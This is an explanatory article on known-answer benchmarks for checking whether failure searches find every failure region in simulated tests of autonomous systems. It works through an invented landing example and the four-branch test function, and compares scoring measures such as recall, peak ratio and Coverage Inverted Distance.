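# Known-answer benchmarks for testing whether a failure search finds every failure region

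## What is a failure region, and why test a search on a problem whose answer is known?

Engineers do much of their testing of autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots in simulation, since field trials are slow and can be dangerous. A failure search is a program that picks the simulated tests, trying to find conditions under which the system fails. It varies the conditions, runs the system and checks the outcome. Failures often come in separate groups with different causes, and a search that has found one group can use all its remaining tests to find more of the same. To learn how prone a method is to this, researchers can run it on a known-answer benchmark, a problem whose groups of failures they already know, and count how many groups it finds. Many of the ideas come from structural reliability, the branch of engineering that calculates how likely a structure is to fail.

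### A landing with two ways to go wrong

In an invented example, an uncrewed aircraft lands itself on a short strip. Its simulation has two *scenario parameters*, the numbers that define one test: the wind along the strip, u₁, and the error in the aircraft's reading of its own height, u₂. Each is measured in standard deviations from its usual value, and the two follow independent standard normal distributions. A tailwind or a height error in one direction moves the touchdown point further along the strip, while a headwind or the opposite error moves it back. The combined effect, v = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, is also a standard normal variable. The aircraft runs off the far end if v reaches 3.5 and comes down in the rough ground before the strip if v drops to −3.

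A *limit-state function* g turns all this into one number, positive where the system succeeds and zero or negative where it fails. For the landing it is

g(u₁, u₂) = min(3.5 − v, 3 + v).

The *failure set* is the set of parameter values with g ≤ 0. The *failure probability* is the chance that parameters drawn from their assumed distribution fall in that set. Here it is Φ(−3.5) + Φ(−3) ≈ 0.00023 + 0.00135 = 0.00158, or about one landing in 630, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) use these standard definitions in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*.

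For a real system, nobody can write g down like this. The only way to learn its value at a point is to run the simulator there, which is why researchers call the system a black box. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) tested an industrial valet-parking system whose simulated car meets a crossing pedestrian. Three parameters defined each test: the car's speed (0.3 to 3 metres per second), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 2 metres per second) and the moment the pedestrian sets off (0 to 5 seconds). Even with only three parameters, finding the shape of the failing area takes a great many runs.

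A *failure region* is a part of the failure set that one counts as a single item, so counting regions requires a rule. The obvious rule counts connected pieces. Overruns and undershoots lie on opposite sides of a wide band of safe landings, so the example has two regions. Another rule counts *design points*. A region's design point is its most probable failure, which in standard normal space is the region's point nearest the origin. The design points are at about (2.47, 2.47) for overruns and (−2.12, −2.12) for undershoots, so this rule also gives two regions. The rules can give different counts. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) has an example that fails when u₁ > 5 or u₂ < −4. Those two areas overlap, so the failure set is one connected piece with two design points. The four-branch function, a widely used test problem, raises the same difficulty.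 To interpret a claim that a method found every region, one therefore needs to know which counting rule was used.

### One failure, a probability, or every region

Running tests at random is the simplest search, but it is inefficient when failures are rare, because a thousand random landings would produce only one or two. An *adaptive sampler* uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones, so it tests more often where problems have already appeared. Some adaptive samplers choose the next test using a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that takes little compute and is fitted to past tests. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), the search on a simulated four-legged robot starts with 10 scenarios, then uses a surrogate to help choose 20 more.

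Failure searches serve different purposes, which people often confuse. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define three tasks. Falsification means finding any one set of disturbances that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failure with the highest probability under the assumed distribution. Failure probability estimation means computing how often failure will occur. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) treats the last task as covering the other two, because a method that maps the distribution of failures will also find individual failures, including the most likely one.

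Finding every failure region is separate from the three tasks, and a search can do all three without it. Suppose an adaptive sampler on the landing problem happens to find an undershoot early and then samples only undershoots. It has falsified the system and found the most likely failure, since the undershoot design point is the nearer one. Its estimate of the failure probability settles at 0.00135, about 15% below the true value of 0.00158, and many engineers would accept that error. Yet it has never found an overrun. If the far end of the strip is moved so that overruns begin at v = 4.5, the estimate is only a quarter of one percent low, but the sampler still finds no overruns. Conversely, a search that returns one overrun and one undershoot has found every region but may not show how likely either is.

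A region that contributes a quarter of a percent of the risk can still matter. It seems negligible if the assumed distribution is right and only the total risk is of interest. But the wind distribution is an assumption about where the aircraft will fly, and winds that are rare over one airfield may be common over another. The regions also need different repairs, since a change that stops the aircraft overrunning may not stop it landing short. Kanjilal and Bect make the related point that, in systems with several failure mechanisms, the analyst needs the contribution of each one as well as the total. Sorokin and colleagues want failures spread over the entire failing area for much the same reason, since failures from one corner may all share a cause.

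Falsification methods for autonomous systems tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). The problem is still open. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two search methods to commercial driving software and lists techniques to counter "mode collapse", where a search narrows to a few kinds of failure, among the improvements still to be made.

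### Why a missed region leaves no trace

Now suppose the sampler finds an overrun first. It uses importance sampling, which draws tests from a shifted distribution in which failures are common, then weights each failure to undo the shift. The sampler centres its tests on the overrun design point and runs a thousand of them. About five hundred fail, all of them overruns. The weighted average is about 0.00023, with a standard error of roughly 6%. This estimate is nearly seven times too low, even though the results look sound.

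Tests drawn from the new centre could in principle reach the undershoots, but each has only about one chance in 25 billion of doing so, which gives a thousand tests about one chance in 25 million. If a test did reach them, its weight would exceed 16 million and the estimated "probability" would jump above 16,000. Such rare, huge estimates keep the method correct on average over endless repetitions. An engineer won't see one in practice, so the measured error reflects only the scatter among overruns.

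Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove the general version. Their variable is standard normal, with failures above γ and below −kγ, and their sampler is centred on γ alone. The landing is the case γ = 3.5 and k ≈ 0.86. Unless the number of runs grows exponentially with γ, the estimate concentrates near the probability of the failures above γ alone, and the measured relative error stays small with high probability. In theory, the sampler can avoid this by aiming part of the sampling at every "dominating point", their term for the most likely failure in each local part of the failure set. With a black box, those points are unknown, and finding them is the original problem. They argue that two popular adaptive sampling methods, the cross-entropy method and subset simulation, carry the same risk.

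A stopping rule based on the same numbers doesn't help. *HOLMES* (2026), a paper on estimating how often manufactured circuits fail, uses the term "false convergence" for cases where the quantity used to decide when to stop becomes stable while the estimate is wrong. One method in its tests met the stopping criterion with an error of 24.5%. The cause was a sampler centred on the wrong place in an 864-dimensional space. That isn't quite the same as missing a second region, but the user sees the same reassuring output.

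A careful engineer might notice the gap by plotting the thousand landings, since none would appear on the headwind side. Corso and colleagues describe coverage measures that quantify such gaps, for example the radius of the largest ball that contains no test. This is useful in two dimensions. With dozens of parameters, however, almost all of the space is empty whatever one does, the measure becomes hard to compute, and an empty patch doesn't show whether there are failures inside it.

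Structural engineers have long known about this difficulty. Rackwitz (2001), in *Reliability analysis*, warned that problems with several critical points, roughly what this literature now calls design points, are less rare than one might wish. Breitung quotes his next remark, that "the most difficult part is to know whether such a problem exists at all," and criticizes subset simulation on the same grounds. He grants that more samples would usually correct a wrong answer, but a user who has only the method's output cannot tell that the answer is wrong.

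### The known-answer test

Because a search's output can't reveal a region it missed, the tester needs a problem whose failure regions are already known. In a *planted problem*, the tester writes a limit-state function whose failure regions follow from the formula. The tester then gives the function to the search as a black box, lets it use its full budget, and compares the failures it returns with the list of known regions. The landing is a small planted problem with two regions. If a search returns five hundred failures and all of them are overruns, it has found only one of the two, however good its error estimate looks.

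Formulas also take very little time to evaluate, so the tester can repeat the whole search many times. Most of these methods use random numbers, so one successful run may just be luck. Breitung ran subset simulation fifty times on a problem with four design points, and only nine runs found all four. On a black-box simulator, each of the other forty-one runs would have returned a set of real failures and a probability, with no sign that the result was incomplete.

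The result is certain for the planted problem, given the author's list of regions, a stated rule for what counts as finding one, and the search's budget and settings. For any other system, it is an inference. A single miss refutes the claim that a method always finds every region, but no number of successes can prove it. Breitung says that examples can expose a method's limits, but that it is practically impossible to show by examples that a method is correct. He credits Rackwitz with the view that a crucial step in developing a new procedure is to construct cases where it breaks down.

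Even a miss on a benchmark is limited evidence about how a search will perform on a particular simulator. A sampler that misses the undershoots in the landing problem might do well on a parking system whose failures lie close together. How well a score on one problem predicts performance on another must depend on what the two have in common, such as the number of parameters, the size and spacing of the regions, and how g behaves between ordinary conditions and failure. For a real simulator, most of these are unknown. Sorokin and colleagues could check directly by covering the parameter space of their two systems with a fine grid of runs, but they expect this to be infeasible for larger systems.

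This matters to armed forces when they accept an autonomous system partly on the basis of simulated tests. Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), test organisations use simulation results and all other relevant test data to judge whether an AI-enabled or autonomous system is effective and survivable, in support of acquisition decisions. (The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.) The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends extensive use of simulation, and lists as one difficulty that black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) covers validating and accrediting the simulations used in operational tests, but even with a perfectly faithful simulator, a search that looks at only some of the conditions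 can miss failures in the rest. In the landing example, engineers might find the overruns, fix them, run the same search around the same conditions and find no failures. The acceptance file would then record a defect found and fixed, but the aircraft would enter service with its more common failure intact. An opponent able to interfere with its height readings could make that failure even more common.

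## How does the four-branch function work, and how many failure regions does it have?

The four-branch function is a test problem built with two inputs and four ways to fail. Structural engineers have tried their methods on it for decades and usually describe it as having several failure regions, or four, but it has only one if a region means a connected piece.

### Formula and history

The function describes a series system, which Moustapha, Parisi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning*, define as a system that fails when at least one of its components fails. Each of the four components has its own limit-state function, and the system's value is the smallest of the four:

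g(x₁, x₂) = the minimum of

- 3 + 0.1(x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ + x₂)/√2
- 3 + 0.1(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁ + x₂)/√2
- (x₁ − x₂) + p
- (x₂ − x₁) + p

The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. The two expressions with a squared term are the curved branches, and the other two are the linear branches. The constant p = k/√2 sets how far the linear branches lie from the origin, and k is commonly set to 6 or 7.

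Sources disagree about who invented the four-branch function. UQTestFuns' *Four-branch Function*, a page in an open-source collection of test problems, credits Katsuki and Frangopol (1994), in *Hyperspace Division Method for Structural Reliability*. Their method was meant for limit-state surfaces on which the probability density peaks at several points, and this function has such a surface. Many later papers, including Marelli and Sudret (2018), *An active-learning algorithm that combines sparse polynomial chaos expansions and bootstrap*, instead credit a doctoral thesis from Delft, Waarts (2000), *Structural reliability using Finite Element Analysis*. The software library OpenTURNS names its version after Waarts, and its page *Using the Waarts four-branch serial system* cites three pages of the thesis. Grooteman (2011), in *An Adaptive Directional Importance Sampling method for structural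 reliability*, refers to a 1997 paper by Borri and Speranzini and says he modified their problem slightly to get "four equally significant design points". His version uses k = 6. If either the 1994 or the 1997 reference is right, Waarts popularized the function but didn't invent it.

This ambiguity matters in practice because "the Waarts function" can mean either setting, and the failure probability for k = 6 is twice that for k = 7. Small errors in the formula matter even more. Marelli and Sudret's paper seems to print (x₁ + x₂)² where the other sources have (x₁ − x₂)². With a plus sign, the curved branches would never reach zero, and the failure set would shrink to two separate half-planes with a total probability of 0.0027. The paper reports 0.00446, which is correct for the minus sign, so the plus sign is presumably a misprint, but anyone who copied the printed formula would still get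 a benchmark with two failure regions.

### Turning the axes

The formula becomes much easier to picture after a rotation by 45 degrees. Let u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. (In the landing problem v stood for the sum; here it stands for the difference.) A rotation changes neither distances from the origin nor the distribution, so u and v are again independent standard normal variables. Since x₁ − x₂ = √2·v, the four expressions collapse into two:

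g = min(3 + 0.2v² − |u|, p − √2·|v|).

The system is therefore safe when |v| < p/√2 = k/2 and |u| < 3 + 0.2v². For k = 6, the safe region is a rectangle 6 units tall and 9.6 wide, with its left and right sides bowed inwards until they are 6 apart at v = 0. The curved branches form these sides and are closest to the origin at v = 0, where u = ±3. The linear branches form the flat top and bottom, at v = ±3 for k = 6 and v = ±3.5 for k = 7.

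Each branch has one design point. In the original coordinates, the design points for k = 6 are the four points (±2.12, ±2.12), all at distance 3 from the origin. For k = 7, the design points of the two curved branches stay the same, and those of the two linear branches move out to (2.47, −2.47) and (−2.47, 2.47).

### One piece or four?

The safe set is bounded. The failure set is everything outside it and forms a single connected region. For k = 6, the straight line from the curved design point at u = 3, v = 0 to the point u = 6, v = 3 stays in the failure set, because the region beyond a curved branch is convex and contains both endpoints. The second endpoint also lies on the linear branch, so the path can continue along v = 3 to the linear design point at u = 0 without entering the safe set. By symmetry, similar paths connect the design points around the other three corners.

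So the four-branch function has one failure region by the connected-pieces rule and four by the design-point rule, much like Breitung's two overlapping half-planes.

Sampling is unlikely to reveal that the four branches' failure regions are connected. The branches for k = 6 meet at u = ±4.8, v = ±3, about 5.7 from the origin, where the probability density is some 100,000 times lower than at a design point. Any path through failures from one branch to the next must cross the area where both branches fail. Each of these four overlaps has a probability of less than 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, and together they make up about a millionth of the total failure probability. Even a sample of 10⁸ random runs, the number used for Marelli and Sudret's reference value, would be expected to put fewer than one point in the four overlaps combined. A plot of the sampled failures therefore shows four separate clumps, and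 "four regions" in papers refers to these concentrations of probability.

The count also depends on the range of the inputs. OpenTURNS plots the function with both inputs between −5 and 5, and Moustapha and colleagues, in problems with few inputs, draw their starting points from a box extending five standard deviations either side of the mean. Every point in an overlap has at least one coordinate beyond 5.5 for k = 6, or beyond 6.3 for k = 7, so within these ranges the failure set has four separate pieces. Simulators nearly always have limits on their parameters, so a tester who counts connected pieces has to state those limits.

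### How much probability each branch holds

A linear branch fails when a single standard normal variable passes k/2, which has probability Φ(−k/2). A curved branch takes one more step. For a given v, the chance that u exceeds 3 + 0.2v² is Φ(−(3 + 0.2v²)), and averaging this over v gives the mass of the branch:

∫ φ(v) Φ(−3 − 0.2v²) dv ≈ 8.79 × 10⁻⁴,

where φ is the standard normal density. That is about 65% of what a straight boundary at distance 3 would hold, since the curved boundary bends away from the origin. The overlaps are so small that the total is just the sum of the four masses.

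| | k = 6 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to each curved branch | 3 | 3 |
| Distance to each linear branch | 3 | 3.5 |
| Mass of each curved branch | 8.79 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.79 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mass of each linear branch | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total failure probability | 4.46 × 10⁻³ | 2.22 × 10⁻³ |
| Share of each curved branch | 20% | 40% |
| Share of each linear branch | 30% | 10% |

Published simulations agree with these sums. For k = 6, Marelli and Sudret give 4.460 × 10⁻³, and Grooteman's near-exact value is 4.492 × 10⁻³. For k = 7, OpenTURNS's *t_SubsetSampling_Waarts_system_series.expout*, the stored output of a software test, has 2.216 × 10⁻³ from a million random runs, with a 90% interval from 2.139 to 2.293 × 10⁻³. (UQTestFuns seems to have swapped the sampling errors of two entries for k = 6. A run of 10⁸ samples should have an error of about 0.15% and a run of 10⁶ about 1.5%, but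 its table has them the other way round.)

Grooteman's phrase "equally significant" is true of the branches' distances but not of their probabilities. With k = 6, a linear branch holds 1.5 times as much probability as a curved one. With k = 7, a curved branch holds nearly four times as much as a linear one. A method that allocates its runs in proportion to probability will therefore neglect the curved branches when k = 6 and the linear branches when k = 7.

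As in the landing problem, the total failure probability can look accurate when a branch is missing, and the usual way of reporting it makes this more likely. Engineers often restate a failure probability p as a *reliability index*, β = −Φ⁻¹(p), which turns large differences in p into small differences in β. Marelli and Sudret remark that, for engineering purposes, their search could have stopped once β was accurate to 5%. For k = 6 the true β is 2.615. Removing one linear branch removes 30% of the failure probability but raises β only to 2.736, an error of 4.6%. A search could therefore miss one of the four branches and still meet the 5% tolerance.

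### What FORM and SORM found

The first-order reliability method (FORM) finds a design point, replaces the failure boundary there with a flat one, and estimates the failure probability as Φ(−β), where β is the design point's distance from the origin. The second-order method (SORM) fits a curved surface at the design point instead. Both require little computation, and Gerasimov and Vořechovský (2023) describe them as the foundation of modern design codes in *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition*. But each normally works from a single design point. Grooteman warns that neither is robust when there are several, and Marelli and Sudret say that both tend to fail on the four-branch function.

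UQTestFuns lists Waarts's results for k = 7. His analytical and random-sampling results are both 2.186 × 10⁻³, close to the sum of the four masses. FORM gave 2.326 × 10⁻⁴, too low by a factor of almost 10, and SORM gave 8.740 × 10⁻⁴, too low by a factor of 2.5.

FORM and SORM each appear to have measured one branch very well and left out the other three. FORM's answer equals Φ(−3.5), the exact mass of one linear branch. SORM's answer equals Φ(−3.13), and the exact mass of one curved branch corresponds to β = 3.128, which rounds to 3.13. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but both answers are unlikely to match single-branch masses by chance.

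It also implies that FORM used the wrong design point by its own standard. The method is supposed to find the nearest failure point, which is at distance 3 on a curved branch, but it apparently found one at distance 3.5 on a linear branch. SORM can't have used the same point, because a linear branch has no curvature to correct and SORM would have given the same answer as FORM. It isn't clear why the two calculations used points on different branches. Gerasimov and Vořechovský note that the usual search for a design point follows the gradient of g, and that engineers may change its starting point to improve the chance of success, so different starting points are one plausible explanation.

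If FORM had reached a curved design point, its estimate would have been Φ(−3) = 1.35 × 10⁻³, only 39% below the true total. This improvement would have been luck, because the flat boundary overstates the curved branch's probability by more than half, which would have partly offset the omission of the other three branches.

There is a simple remedy when the engineer knows the components. UBC's *System Reliability* (2024) explains that for certain series systems one can run FORM on each component separately and obtain the system's failure probability from the results. Here the system's probability is nearly the sum of the branch probabilities. The four FORM estimates sum to 3.17 × 10⁻³, which is 42% too high because FORM treats the curved boundaries as flat. Using Waarts's SORM value for each curved branch and Φ(−3.5) for each linear one gives 2.21 × 10⁻³, within half a percent of the true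 value. Second-order accuracy was therefore sufficient for this problem, and the single-point calculation was wrong because it left out the other three branches.

That remedy requires access to the four expressions, and a black box returns only their minimum. Studies differ on whether to assume this access. Grooteman fits a separate approximation to each component, arguing that every run yields all four values anyway, and Moustapha and colleagues also prefer separate surrogate models. This is sensible if the components are available, but a method that receives four labelled values has effectively been told that there are four ways to fail, so its score shouldn't be compared with that of a method given only g.

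### What the function tests

The function mainly tests whether a search explores more than one direction. Its four design points are spaced 90 degrees apart around the origin, so a search can easily find one and miss the rest.

The four-branch function doesn't test whether a search can find any failure at all, because following g downhill from any safe point leads to one. Each of the four expressions keeps falling in some direction, so their minimum has no low point where a downhill search could get stuck. The only uncertainty is which branch the search will reach.

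However, the slopes favour some branches. At the origin with k = 6, the curved branches have the value 3 and the linear ones 4.24, although all four boundaries are equally far away. A search guided by the values of g is therefore initially biased towards the curved branches. Dividing the two linear expressions by √2 would remove the difference without changing the failure set. Gerasimov and Vořechovský note more generally that rewriting a limit-state function in this way can change the results of methods that rely on its values. Two benchmarks with identical failure regions can therefore differ in difficulty, which is a reason to publish the formula for g along with the list of regions.

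The other difficulty is that g has a crease wherever the smallest expression changes from one to another. One crease runs straight through the origin, where the two curved branches are equal, and others run out to the corners. Most surrogate models assume a smooth function, and Moustapha and colleagues explain that this makes a system's combined limit-state function hard to approximate. Even so, sampling methods that use surrogates have estimated the total failure probability accurately from a few hundred runs.

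The four-branch function lacks much of what makes a simulator hard to test. It has only two inputs, so one can plot the whole problem, and plain random testing solves it. For k = 7, the rarest branch turns up about once in 4,300 runs, so 20,000 random runs have roughly a 98% chance of hitting all four branches. The function separates good methods from bad ones only when they are limited to far fewer runs than that. A problem with 50 inputs and failures a thousand times rarer would be much harder.

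The four-branch function's output is also unusually helpful, because every run returns a noise-free number that shows how close the system came to failing. The function has no flat areas, where every nearby test would return the same value and give a search no direction to follow. Gerasimov and Vořechovský list real cases where the output jumps, is noisy, is only pass or fail, or is missing for some inputs, and they expect most approximation methods to break down completely on such problems.

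All four branches extend to infinity, so a search that goes far enough from the origin in any direction will find failures. A small pocket of failure surrounded by safe conditions is much easier to miss. Gerasimov and Vořechovský's method divides the space into triangles, or their equivalent in more dimensions, and treats a triangle as safe if all its corners are safe. They acknowledge that this can miss a small pocket inside a triangle, and they offer no guarantee of finding every pocket. An autonomous vehicle that hits a pedestrian only within a narrow window of speeds and start times would have such a pocket, and a perfect result on the four-branch function would be very weak evidence that a search could find it.

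## How is recall of failure regions scored?

When a search finishes on a planted problem, the tester has a list of failing tests and a list of known regions. How the tester turns these lists into a score can change which of two searches ranks higher, and under some common scoring methods, a search that has missed half the regions still scores high.

### Recall and complete recovery

*Recall* is the share of known failure regions that a search finds. In its simplest form, every region counts equally:

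recall by count = (regions found) / (regions known).

The alternative weights each region by its probability mass:

recall by mass = (total mass of the regions found) / (total mass of all known regions).

Recall by mass suits an engineer who trusts the assumed distribution and mainly wants to know the total risk. Recall by count is better for someone who wants a list of defects to repair, or who expects the system to encounter conditions that are rare under that distribution.

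Both scores describe a single run. For repeated runs, testers can average the recall, and they can also give the *complete-recovery rate*:

complete-recovery rate = (runs that found every known region) / (all runs).

Average recall doesn't determine the complete-recovery rate. Suppose a search averages 90% recall on a problem with ten regions. It may find all ten regions in nine runs out of ten and none in the other, which makes its complete-recovery rate 90%. Or it may miss the same region every time, which makes the rate zero. Running the search again would soon make up for an occasional bad run, but it would never reveal a region that the search always misses. Publishing how often the search found each region would help readers tell these cases apart.

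In Breitung's test of subset simulation, nine of fifty runs (18%) found all four design points. If each of the other runs found between one and three, the average recall could be anywhere from 39% to 80%. With only fifty runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of complete recovery is about 10% to 31%, and even a search that succeeded in all fifty could have a true failure rate of nearly 6%.

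### Peak ratio

Multimodal optimisation is the search for all the highest points of a function instead of just one, and it has a standard version of these scores. Li, Engelbrecht and Epitropakis, in *Benchmark Functions for CEC’2013 Special Session and Competition on Niching Methods*, assembled 20 test problems for a competition at the Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC). The problems have between one and 20 inputs and up to 216 equally high peaks. The main score is

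peak ratio = (peaks found, summed over all runs) / (known peaks × number of runs),

which is average recall by count. Their "success rate" is the complete-recovery rate.

Other papers use the same names for different measures. In *Benchmarking HillVallEA for the GECCO 2019 Competition on Multimodal Optimization* (2019), which uses the same 20 problems, "success rate" means the share of reported solutions that are distinct true peaks, usually called precision. In *Modified CMA-ES Algorithm for Multi-Modal Optimization* (2024), Karunarathne, Bala and colleagues use "peak ratio" for the gap between the best value found and the true optimum, which an algorithm can close by finding just one optimal solution. The gap was close to zero on most of their 16 problems, each with 10 or 20 equally good solutions, and they conclude that their algorithm can find all of them. However, they also report an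 average precision of 0.869 and an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.668, which together imply a recall of only about 54%.

Peak ratio counts only the highest peaks, so it leaves out less likely failure regions. Suppose an optimiser looks for the most probable failures of the four-branch function. The function's four design points are equal peaks when k = 6, but when k = 7 the two on the linear branches become lower, local peaks. A search that found only the two curved branches would then have a peak ratio of 100%.

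The 2013 problems now have successors. Karunarathne and colleagues list the old set's weaknesses as limited scalability, low dimensionality and too little separation between competitive methods. *New Tunable Test Problems for Benchmarking Niching Methods for Multimodal Optimization* (Ahrari, Fieldsend and colleagues, 2024) presented replacements, and the 2025 competition at GECCO, another evolutionary computation conference, used a new set of scalable, tunable problems. The latest version, for CEC's 2026 *Competition on Benchmarking Niching Methods for Multimodal Optimization*, adds control over how strongly the inputs interact, from fully separable to fully correlated.

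A tester can make a planted problem from any of these functions by declaring a failure wherever the value is close enough to the peak height. A strict threshold puts each peak in its own region, but loosening it merges neighbouring regions, leaving fewer regions than peaks.

### What counts as one region?

A recall score can depend heavily on how failure regions are counted. When the inputs of the four-branch function are unbounded, its failures form one connected piece with four design points. A search's first failing test therefore gives 100% recall if regions are connected pieces, but 25% if they are design points.

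A third rule counts causes. In the landing example, the overruns are one region under either of the other rules, but they can come from a tailwind or a misread height, so an engineer might have to make two repairs. Software testers often count this way. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) defines the fault detection ratio as the number of faults a set of tests detects divided by the number present. *VPP-ART* (2021) mentions a criticism of simply counting failures, that several may come from a single fault.

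Counting causes comes closest to what a repair team needs, but it requires a diagnosis for every failure. Diagnosis is easy on the four-branch function if each branch stands for one cause, since the tester can check which of the four expressions is negative. On a simulator, someone has to work out why each test failed, and two engineers may reasonably disagree about whether there is one cause or two.

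### What counts as finding it?

The most lenient rule counts a region as found if at least one failing test lies inside it. This is adequate if an engineer will investigate every failure by hand. The tester must still decide whether to score every test that the search ran or only the failures in its final answer. The choice matters because a surrogate-based search might hit a region once by luck among its starting points and never return to it. *Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization* (2015), a survey, gives a strict rule that scores only the final answer. A peak counts only if some member of the algorithm's last population is within a distance of 0.1 of it, so a peak that the algorithm visited and then abandoned doesn't count.

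In the rule used by Li and colleagues, the scorer goes through the candidate solutions from best to worst and accepts one if its value is within ε of the peak height and it is more than a set radius from every solution already accepted. The competition used five values of ε, from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The scorer never compares candidates with the known positions of the peaks, so it can count one peak twice if ε is loose and the radius is small. One of their functions has five equal peaks spaced 0.2 apart. At ε = 0.1, the acceptable part of each peak is about 0.024 wide, so a radius much smaller than that would allow two candidates from the same peak.

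Several failing tests in a region give better evidence of its size and likelihood than one does. The most demanding scoring rules measure whether the search has covered the whole region, which an engineer needs to know before telling operators which conditions to avoid. These rules use a *reference set*, a dense collection of known failing inputs that stands in for the true failure set. According to Sorokin and colleagues, an earlier study by Nabhan and others scored a search by the share of failing grid points that lay within a fixed distance of a test it had found.

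*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) uses samples from the true failure distribution instead of a grid. A true failure counts as covered if the search produced at least one sample in its neighbourhood, which is defined by its k nearest neighbours among the true failures (this k is unrelated to the four-branch constant). These samples weight each region roughly in proportion to its probability mass, whereas an even grid weights regions by volume.

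Scoring by nearest neighbours can overstate recall of rare regions. If a region supplies k or fewer of the true samples, each sample's neighbourhood must extend into another region to include k neighbours. Tests in that other region can then make the rare region count as covered even though the search missed it.

### Four scores for one search

Suppose a search on the four-branch function with k = 7 finds both curved branches, estimates their masses exactly, and misses both linear branches. Its recall is 50% by count but 79% by mass, because the curved branches hold most of the failure probability.

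Many papers on reliability methods report the error in the estimated failure probability instead of either kind of recall. For an estimate p̂ of a true probability p, the relative error is |p̂ − p|/p. In this example it is 21%, which equals the share of the probability mass that the search missed. The reliability index β is only 2.6% off, at 2.919 instead of 2.845, so the search would meet the 5% tolerance of Marelli and Sudret even though it missed half the regions.

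| Branches found (k = 7) | Recall by count | Recall by mass | Error in β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both curved | 50% | 79% | 2.6% |
| Both linear | 50% | 21% | 16% |
| One curved | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| All but one linear | 75% | 90% | 1.2% |

A search that finds one curved branch has a smaller error in β than a search that finds both linear branches, even though it finds half as many regions. An engineer who wanted a list of defects would rank the second search higher.

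In these cases a missed region makes the estimate too low, but Kanjilal and Bect give an example where it doesn't. Their system fails when |θ₁θ₂| ≥ 12, where θ₁ and θ₂ are independent standard normal variables, so there are four identical failure regions, one in each quadrant. Subset simulation, which moves a population of tests towards failure in stages, didn't reach all four in a typical run. It estimates the failure probability by multiplying the fractions of tests that pass each stage. By symmetry these fractions are the same in every quadrant, so losing all the tests in one quadrant introduces no systematic error. Kanjilal and Bect also designed a directional version that keeps tests in every quadrant. It explored all four regions but estimated the probability slightly less accurately. With 1,000 tests per stage, the root-mean-square error of log₁₀ p̂, where p̂ is the estimated probability,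 was 0.32 for the directional version and 0.29 for standard subset simulation, so this score alone favours the method that missed regions.

Averaging estimates over repeated runs can also hide large errors in the individual runs. On another test function, with 500 tests per stage, the average of 10,000 standard runs was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, very close to the true 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the runs gave estimates that were far too low, but a minority of large overestimates raised the average. An engineer who did only one run would probably get one of the low estimates.

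### Coverage Inverted Distance

Sorokin and colleagues score coverage with the Coverage Inverted Distance (CID). For each point in the reference set, the scorer measures the distance to the nearest failing test that the search found. CID is the mean of these distances:

CID = (1/|Z|) × Σ d(z), summed over every reference point z in Z.

A lower CID is better, and zero means the search found every reference point exactly. In an illustration with two failure regions of similar size, Sorokin and colleagues get 0.084 for good coverage of both, 0.163 for a few tests in each, and 0.237 for good coverage of one and none of the other. CID ranks these three cases sensibly because the missed region is large.

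It can fail when the missed region is small. Suppose there are 100 reference points. A search covers 95 of them well, with a nearest test at distance 0.02, and completely misses a region containing the other five, which are 0.5 from the nearest test. Its CID is

(95 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.044.

A search that covers the regions evenly but more coarsely, with every reference point 0.044 from the nearest test, has the same CID as the search that missed a region, even though it missed none. If every distance were 0.05, its score would be worse.

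Several simple changes to the scoring would reveal the missed region. The largest distance is 0.5 for the search that missed it and 0.044 for the other search. The root-mean-square distance, which gives more weight to long gaps, is 0.113 against 0.044. Nabhan's rule gives 95% against 100% with a threshold of 0.1, but with a threshold of 0.03 it gives 95% against zero, which favours the search that missed the region. The clearest option is to calculate CID separately for each region, if the tester knows which reference points belong to the same region.

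Sorokin and colleagues also argue that CID allows a fair comparison between test sets of different sizes, since it averages over the reference set and not over the tests. CID does average this way, but a search that runs more tests still has an advantage. Each extra failing test either lowers CID, by shortening the distance from some reference point to its nearest test, or leaves it unchanged.

### Budget and the random-testing baseline

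Random testing also finds regions, so a recall score means little until one knows how many regions the same number of random tests would have found. If a region fills a share q of the sampled space, the chance that at least one of N independent random tests lands in it is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

*Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) gives this formula for the probability of detecting at least one failure, which software testers call the P-measure. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) mentions the drawback that the P-measure doesn't distinguish between finding one failure and finding many. Applying the formula to each region separately and averaging the results gives the expected recall of random testing.

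If each test has a q = 0.001 chance of hitting a region, the first hit takes 1,000 tests on average, but 1,000 tests have only a 63% chance of producing one. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 tests. Stricter rules require more tests for the same 95% chance. Hitting all of four such regions takes about 4,400, and getting five failing tests in one region takes about 9,200.

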